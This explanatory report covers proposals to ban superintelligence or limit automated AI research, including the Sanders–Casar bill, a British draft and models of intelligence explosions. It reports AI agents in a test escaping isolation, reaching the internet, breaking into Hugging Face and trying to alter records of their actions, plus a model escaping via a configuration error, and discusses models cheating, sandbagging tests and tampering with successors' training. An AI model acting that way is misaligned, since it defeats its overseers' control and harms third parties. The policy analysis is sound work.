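# Restraining superintelligence and automated AI research while leaving other AI free

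## What a narrow limit would restrain and what it would leave alone

A narrow limit on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrain the building of superintelligence, automated AI research, or both, and leave other AI alone. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. In automated AI research, AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human labour. Under such a limit, a hospital could still use AI to read scans, and a software firm could still sell programming assistants. Supporters include scientists, legislators and the head of one of the companies that the rule would bind. Some critics think a narrow limit is far too weak, and others want no limit at all.

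### How companies build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one in stages. In pretraining, a large cluster of chips adjusts billions of numbers inside a program until it predicts text, mostly from the internet, well. This can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In post-training, the model attempts tasks in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and the developers reinforce whatever led to success. They can repeat this on the same model, so it may keep improving for some time without being pretrained again.

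A finished model is in effect a file, so its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say the number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes models that match expert researchers and need no more computing power to run than today's, and today's models do not yet match experts in every area. Still, it shows why so much attention goes to what companies do with their own models internally.

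A coding agent is an AI product that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. A user describes a fault or a feature; the agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Such products are recent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Much of AI research is writing and running software, so a good agent for ordinary programming can also be used, to some degree, for the dangerous purpose of automating AI research.

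A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, handles many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system about as good as people at most tasks. Superintelligence is more capable than that, but definitions differ on how much more. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* uses the word only for fully autonomous systems that outcompete humans across all tasks. A law based on the institute's definition would therefore cover a system that beat every living mathematician, lawyer and programmer but still needed human direction, while a law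 based on the newspaper's would not. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

Automated AI research, by contrast, is an activity that comes in degrees, and it can happen before superintelligence exists. Chan and colleagues think it may well arrive before the automation of most other work, because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows best. When AI systems build better AI systems that then build still better ones, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Writers disagree on whether this has begun, mostly because they mean different things by it. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant that AI was playing a growing part in building its successors. Two months later, the Bulgarian news site Actualno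 reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") that it was not yet possible, by which it meant a system designing its successor with no human involvement. The worry behind both usages is an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress would happen in months or less.

### Outcome, process and input limits

An outcome limit prohibits building any system above a stated level of ability, whatever the method. A process limit restricts how developers build systems, especially how much of the research AI does. Both can be narrow. An input limit restricts the resources used in AI development, most often computing power. It is broader because it applies to developers regardless of what they are building or whether humans or AI do the research.

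A company might sell a coding agent to banks while its own engineers use the same agent to improve its next model. This is close to ordinary practice. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. The share of research and development that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about the six months to August. OpenAI reports that it uses code-executing agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models.

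Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, which is an outcome limit. Such a limit would not change how this company works. The banks would keep their product, and the agents could do all of the research, as long as the next model stayed below the limit. Problems would arise late in development, because developers find out what a model can do largely by building and testing it. The rule would therefore need either a reliable forecast or checks partway through training.

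Under a process limit, the banks would again keep their product, but the engineers would have to change how they work. Anthropic adopted a mild version for itself on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at furthering upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For legislation, Amodei floated a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). As worded, the rule covers only the new model, so the company's older agent could continue the research in the meantime. The rule also covers only one purpose, which keeps it narrow but makes it awkward to apply, because an agent that repairs data-handling software shared by the product and training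 teams is working for both.

A cap on computing power would apply no matter who wrote the code. The company with its agents, a competitor that still relied on human researchers, and a laboratory training a very large model for drug discovery would all face the same limit on their next training run. Depending on how it was drafted, the cap might even cover the chips that serve the banks. OpenAI once suggested a milder version, in which the most advanced developers would agree to slow the growth of the computing power they use to create new models.

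Real proposals often mix these kinds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Amodei announced the 14-day rule, outlines five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit on "full" recursive self-improvement. Others, such as risk assessments and independent testing, would also apply to commercial models. Someone who says they support "Amodei's plan" may therefore be supporting much more than a narrow limit.

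### From a general pause to narrower demands

The first widely known demand was broad. On 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

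"Pause Giant AI Experiments" said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The letter resembles an outcome limit in form, since it names a level of power that new systems must not exceed. But it set that level at the best model then in existence, and everything that came next exceeded it, including every model behind the coding agents of 2026. The letter also did not explain how anyone would check compliance, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

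No pause followed the letter, and six months later Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, blamed competition between the companies, but considered the letter a success because it had made the danger a respectable subject. He had not yet narrowed his demand. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he still wanted to halt all models more powerful than the existing ones until they could meet agreed safety standards.

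In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence alone, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public wants it, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, argued that most people want AI as a tool they control, to cure cancer or prevent traffic accidents, and that superintelligence would in effect be a new and smarter species. He also thought a ban on one profitable technology was realistic, because governments had eventually banned human cloning after scientists and the public came to regard it with disgust. The failure of the institute's 2023 pause letter probably influenced him too, although he did not say so in that interview. The new statement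 drew a broader coalition, from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. It has also collected about 134,000 signatures, some four times as many as the pause letter, though the narrower wording cannot explain all of the added support, because public alarm about AI also grew in those years.

Most of the people inside the companies who came to support a narrow limit had never asked for a broader pause. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing down made little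 sense to him in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compared looking for the risks of later systems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. He still rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states might get there first and the benefits are too large to give up.

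Anthropic has a commercial interest in his position. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and it earns its money from the products that a narrow limit would spare. This does not make the argument wrong, but it does mean that the institute and the company reached similar-looking demands for different reasons, and they would probably disagree about where a limit should eventually lead.

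### The situation in late 2026

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023, but that they still cheat, disobey instructions and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. Amodei sees AI passing human ability in one domain after another, though the Los Angeles Times judged in September that current systems were nowhere close to superintelligent. A run of accidents during testing moved the subject into high politics. In July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to take tests of hacking skill in isolation from one another. Instead they set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest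 models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), for the Associated Press, reports that OpenAI halted development of its models afterwards and again in September. The September pause, which lasted 11 days by The Tribune's count, came after a research model escaped onto the internet through a configuration error. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and by late that month OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic, which has disclosed similar but less severe incidents, postponed pretraining its next model from November to January but continued to release new ones. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September, they agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Trump then told reporters that the United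 States would not be "putting on brakes".

People who accept all of this still disagree on four questions about a narrow limit. Can a rule separate automated AI research from the commercial coding agents that run on the same models and do much of the same work? Could a rival government or company detect a developer taking the forbidden step inside its own data centres? How much of AI's economic and scientific value would those who keep to the limit have to give up? And would a limit end the race, or would rivals still hurry up to it and wait there, able to cross it quickly?

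## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence itself

The case for prohibiting superintelligence itself rests on national self-interest. A country that builds a superintelligence may be unable to control it, as it could a missile, and would then be in as much danger as its rivals. Supporters of a ban conclude that nobody would gain from such a system, so each government has its own reason to stop short of superintelligence and can go on competing over chips, robots, medicines and every kind of AI that people can direct. Max Tegmark made this argument in a 2024 essay, "The AGI Entente Delusion" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). His institute and other campaigners have since tried to turn it into policy in Washington and London.

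### When stopping is in a government's own interest

Suppose a government thinks that whoever builds a superintelligence has a 10% chance of keeping control of it. The government values victory over a rival at 1, defeat by a rival that keeps control at −1, and loss of control at −10, whoever built the system. If the rival abstains, building has an expected value of −8.9 and abstaining has a value of 0, so the government should abstain. Building would make sense only if the government were more than about 91% sure of keeping control.

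The choice is much closer if the rival is certain to build and the government could build first. Building still comes to −8.9, while abstaining comes to −9.1, so the government would race for a tiny gain. But if haste cut its chance of keeping control from 10% to 5%, building would come to −9.45, and abstaining would again be better. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government pessimistic enough about control needs little trust in its rivals to abstain, whereas a moderately hopeful one needs to know what they are doing.

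The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that control would probably fail. President Trump has given little sign of believing this. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, however, so he may not have been thinking of uncontrollable systems.

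Advocates have tried to tailor their arguments to each government. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), which it sent to the White House on 14 March, opens with the need to protect the presidency. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the document, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, now the Republican leader in the Senate. He asked for a moratorium on any new AI with "the potential to escape human control", such as systems that could improve or copy themselves. He argued that such systems could undermine executive power, and that keeping AI under human control was critical to American dominance in national security. He did not make the moratorium conditional on China doing the same.

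Van Beek's test concerns control rather than intelligence. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, but they had escaped their test environment. Van Beek was probably thinking of systems that nobody could shut down, but "potential to escape" could cover much more. Besides the moratorium, he recommended off-switches for all advanced AI, a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion, and licences for large clusters of advanced chips. Adopting all his recommendations would have gone well beyond a narrow limit.

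### The October 2025 statement

The institute's public statement of 22 October 2025 has only one demand, a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence". The ban would therefore apply inside the laboratory, before a company had anything to sell. The signatories would lift it only once most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Developers would thus have to convince both scientists and the public before building superintelligence.

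The statement does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met, how much agreement among scientists would be enough, or whether "public" means the people of one country or of the world. Scientists would also have to agree about the safety of a system that did not yet exist. That might be impossible without some of the research the ban would stop, though some supporters may see this as an advantage.

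Bloomberg listed Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a co-founder of Apple among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, counted five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders. Some prominent Chinese computer scientists also signed. In a poll released with the statement, about two in three American adults said that nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. This suggests public support for the idea, but respondents did not have to weigh a particular law or its drawbacks.

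Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the statement gave no details on how to carry out a moratorium, and that doing so would be difficult. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Both points seem fair. Laws that carry prison sentences must define words that a petition can leave undefined, and in 2026 campaigners and legislators began to draft such laws.

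### The British draft

ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted a bill for Britain with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom and begin a British effort to lead negotiations on an international agreement. It would also "monitor and restrict" the precursors to superintelligence, meaning abilities or systems that come shortly before it. This is milder than the ban on superintelligence, because a regulator could monitor one system, attach conditions to another and leave a third alone. How narrow the law would be depends almost entirely on what the regulator counted as precursors and how severely it restricted them.

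One British lawmaker made the self-interest argument in terms of sovereignty. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he told colleagues that a superintelligence built in Britain would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". This argument does not depend on what other countries do, so it suits a country that cannot control the race. But a British ban could do little by itself, because a rogue system built in California or Beijing could presumably reach British infrastructure too.

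MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the MP Alex Sobel was due to present the measure as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would be a private member's bill, one put forward by an individual legislator rather than the government. Such bills seldom become law, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to an issue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's American bill goes much further. They introduced it on 23 September 2026, according to their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill did not yet have a number. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Sanders had introduced it on 3 September. But that day the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced only "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation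 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet out.

The definition changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, proposed two tests for superintelligence, and a system that met either would be illegal. The performance test covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The disempowerment test covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

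By 23 September the performance test had become harder to meet. The release now described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", so a system that only equalled people would no longer qualify. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself in almost the same way. The disempowerment test now included destroying humanity as well as disempowering it, and the release no longer referred to undermining the government. Critics who quote "match or exceed" are therefore criticising the early September summary, not the bill as its sponsors introduced it.

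The ban would be permanent. The October 2025 statement describes conditions for ending a prohibition, but the sponsors' summaries describe none for superintelligence. Congress could still repeal the law if scientists and the public changed their minds.

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that this means systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would perform that many in about 29 days, and the leading companies have far larger clusters. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold. The pause would therefore stop the successors of practically every leading model, whether or not anyone expected them to be superintelligent. In effect the pause is an input limit, closer to proposals to cap computing power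 than to a ban on superintelligence.

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. A small model that reads hospital scans would fall below the threshold. A very large model for designing drugs might exceed it, and its developer would then have to wait until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. An administration could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

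Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

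The penalties would apply to breaches of both the ban and the pause, and to attempts to evade either. People could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. During the pause, an engineer could therefore risk prison for training a model that used enough computing power, even if it was no more dangerous than those already on sale.

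The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work on this with the State Department. Sanders compares this effort to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But the American restrictions would not depend on a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without one.

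Their objection is weak against the ban on superintelligence but stronger against the pause. If a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, the United States loses nothing by forgoing one, even if China refuses to do the same. But the pause would also stop American companies from building better systems that people can control, and a rival that continued would gain from those. The self-interest argument does not cover those systems, so the sponsors need to defend the pause on other grounds, such as the recent accidents or the need for time to write rules.

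The bill has little chance of passing soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and Trump told the United Nations he wanted to encourage "superintelligence". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

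### Applying the definitions to a current model

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on the day Sanders announced the bill. Astra would arguably have met the performance test in the early summary. A model that can translate a contract, explain a tax rule and correct a program as well as an ordinary adult already matches human performance across a fairly broad range of tasks. The early wording could therefore have outlawed a product companies were already buying.

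The stricter wording of 23 September probably does not cover Astra, but that depends on whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. If a regulator listed 40 domains of mental work, and a model beat the average adult in 30 of them but the best specialists in only four, the model would be superintelligent by the first standard and far from it by the second. The sponsors' summaries leave the choice of standard unclear. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement uses the higher one, describing superintelligence as AI that far outperforms *all* humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

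The choice of tasks matters as much. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance-style projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video games. When they published it in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects, although similar systems were already scoring highly on tests of isolated skills. Newer models have probably done better since, but a law that measured short tasks could still take effect years before one that measured whole projects.

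The clause on modification in the early summary adds another complication. It prevents a company from stopping just short of the limit and leaving the last step to a customer, but it also requires a regulator to judge what a model would do after more post-training or with better tools, and what counts as "easily". Developers often improve finished models in these ways, so a product could be lawful when it went on sale and become unlawful after someone discovered a better way of using it.

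The disempowerment test avoids the problem of averages because it depends only on whether a system could do one terrible thing. A system that is only good at designing viruses might fail it. But nobody can run the experiment, so a regulator would have to infer the danger from partial evidence, such as skill at hacking or manipulation, and experts would disagree about that evidence. The earlier mention of "undermining" the government added to the difficulty, because people already use ordinary AI to produce political propaganda, which could count as undermining.

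Sanders and Casar could reply that Congress often states a general aim and leaves an agency to set the technical standards. The new department, with its scientific board, could decide which people to compare a system with and on which tasks, and revise the list as AI changed. The sponsors have already narrowed the wording once, and they could also argue that failing to ban a superintelligence may be catastrophic, which is a worse mistake than wasting money and time by banning a harmless product.

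These replies are reasonable, but they have drawbacks. If the department sets the threshold, Congress is voting for a limit without knowing where it will be, and a later administration could move it. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that fails to make clear what it forbids, so a law that threatens 20 years in prison has to be more precise than ordinary regulation. Erring on the side of caution means restricting some commercial AI, which a narrow limit is supposed to leave alone.

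### The need for earlier warning signs

Even with a perfect definition, nobody could be certain that a system was superintelligent until it existed. Regulators who waited for proof might then have to destroy a system that could resist them or copy itself elsewhere. The drafters therefore need something they can measure earlier.

Computing power is one candidate for the threshold, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. This may be why the sponsors chose it for the interim pause. But it measures the resources used in training, not the ability of the resulting system. Researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same number of calculations, so a threshold that is already too high may permit even more capable systems in two years.

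The alternative is to look for precursors. Roll Call reports that the American bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the capacity for self-modification only as a warning sign. This difference could determine whether a company has to withdraw a product or just report on it. ControlAI's phrase "monitor and restrict" could mean either.

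A good warning sign would appear after the useful commercial systems and before the dangerous ones. Deception appears too early, since current systems already cheat and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide what they had done. A strict ban on models that can deceive people might remove every leading model from sale. Help with biological weapons is a serious danger in its own right, but it is weak evidence that a system is close to superintelligence, because a narrow scientific model might offer it.

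The sponsors could answer that developers could remove a dangerous ability under supervision and then continue. That may work for some abilities, but it is hard to tell whether training has removed an ability or only taught the model not to show it. A model that can deceive its testers might also perform badly on tests on purpose. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring tests at intervals during training and limiting how much computing power developers add between them. They would still be relying on ability to grow fairly steadily between tests.

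Casar said on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In his written statement, he promised an immediate halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Self-modification matters most because, if AI systems did all the research, a model that looked safe at one inspection might have a superintelligent successor before the next. A ban on superintelligence may therefore be enforceable only if the law also limits how much of the research AI does.

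## Why automated AI research is treated as the dangerous step

The worry about automated AI research is that progress would become too fast for regulators, or a company's own safety staff, to react, even if the system doing the research is not dangerous in itself. Whether that would happen depends on the strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate.

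Speed matters partly because many defences depend on slow physical work. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines quickly, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to reach patients one at a time. Oversight would also weaken, because researchers who no longer did the work would have fewer chances to notice faults and might eventually lose the skill. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with the training of its successors. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from the University of Oxford, that faster progress would widen the gap between a leading company and a rival a few months behind. But preventing faster progress could delay medical cures by years.

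### How the loop would work

Suppose a company has a model that can do everything its researchers do. Chan and colleagues estimate that with as much computing power as OpenAI has, the company could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands.

The copies look for improvements to the software, such as better training methods, cleaner data or more efficient code. If one of them finds a way to run the model with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If another finds a better training method, the next model is better at research. Either way, more copies or better ones then look for the next improvement.

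Other technologies have loops like this. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, for example, but people still did most of the designing, so the tools sped up only part of the work. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the process. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow that much.

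AI can also improve hardware, but that loop is much slower. A company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes years to manufacture and install in data centres. According to Ord, an AI system can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, a better method of pretraining takes months to produce results, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software and ask what would happen if the stock of chips stayed the same.

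### What r measures

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion is not guaranteed, because ideas tend to get harder to find. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, companies have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. AI research would speed up only if the automated workforce grew fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

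The returns to research effort, r, compare the two forces. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Chan and colleagues' supplementary model defines it more exactly:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra progress extra researchers produce, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r, which is λ/β, is above 1.

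How fast things change depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, r, does not determine it alone. The table below sets β at 1, close to the average estimate, and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Pace reaches ten times the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 15.7 months | 7.6 years | never |
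| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.8 years | never |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 1.3 months | 2.2 years | after 2.6 years |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 12 hours | 9.7 months | after 8.7 months |

At r = 0.8, the software still improves about a thousandfold, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so by the end the pace has fallen to a quarter of its original level. At r = 1, the pace stays constant. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates over a few years, which might leave governments some time to respond. At r = 1.9, most of the improvement happens in the final few weeks.

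Chan and colleagues take their values from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Progress would then be ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The 17 months would start when AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do. The calculation also assumes that r stays the same and that computing power and data do not run short.

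The estimates of r are very uncertain, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals extend below 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. The data also come from a period in which companies were adding chips rapidly, and some software improvements only help in very large models. With a fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r.

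The 17-month figure may also be too short. It is based on an average λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ord describes λ as at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. That is still fast, so the more important uncertainty is whether r is above 1 at all.

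### What could stop it

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Twenty million automated researchers sharing one company's chips might spend much of their time waiting, or they might make up for the shortage by choosing better experiments and designing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of staff and computing power changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

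Whitfill and Wu focus on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips would stop the loop of AI improving AI, unless ideas were getting easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without AI's help. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible.

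Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The version that counted raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, which made an explosion look possible. The version that counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The answers differ because each calculation became cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive. More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself, because it makes experiments cheaper but raises the effective size of the largest models in the same proportion.

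Neither answer is secure, since Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that comes from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year and experiments took 90%. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know. Much depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that AI might get better at it.

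Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have responded by relying more on post-training with checkable tasks. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change code, run it and see whether training got faster. It suits biology less, because laboratory experiments are slow and often give unclear results.

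An intelligence explosion could improve some abilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities, such as optimising software and solving mathematical problems, than in the broad range of abilities that the economy needs. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited computing power, current training methods might not produce good performance on tasks where nobody has a clean way to score the answers. If so, a company could automate much of its research without getting a superintelligence. But automated researchers might also discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

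Tasks that resist automation cause a similar problem inside the research process. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power. If AI reduces one part's use to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, training becomes at most twice as efficient, however capable the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends when the easy part cannot be improved further. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that pretraining is the hard part, because it takes a long and expensive run to tell whether a change works at full scale. Agents can test new prompts or tools much more cheaply. Theoretical work that Chan and colleagues cite shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest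 to automate.

### How short the loop can get

In the table above, the 12 hours given for the tenth doubling at r = 1.9 is hard to believe, because pretraining a large model can take months. Repeated post-training might avoid that delay, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far it could go. Their equation treats progress as continuous, so it sets no minimum time between one improvement and the next.

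Ord builds his analysis around that missing quantity, the time it takes to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time. He illustrates it with a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, progress would settle at one doubling every three months. Speed would still rise 16-fold a year, but it would never become infinite.

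Ord proves that, in general, if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. He thinks such a minimum very likely exists. Some loops take only seconds, but he expects those to soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress will start at human speed, accelerate as machines take over the work, continue at a high but steady growth rate, and finally level off.

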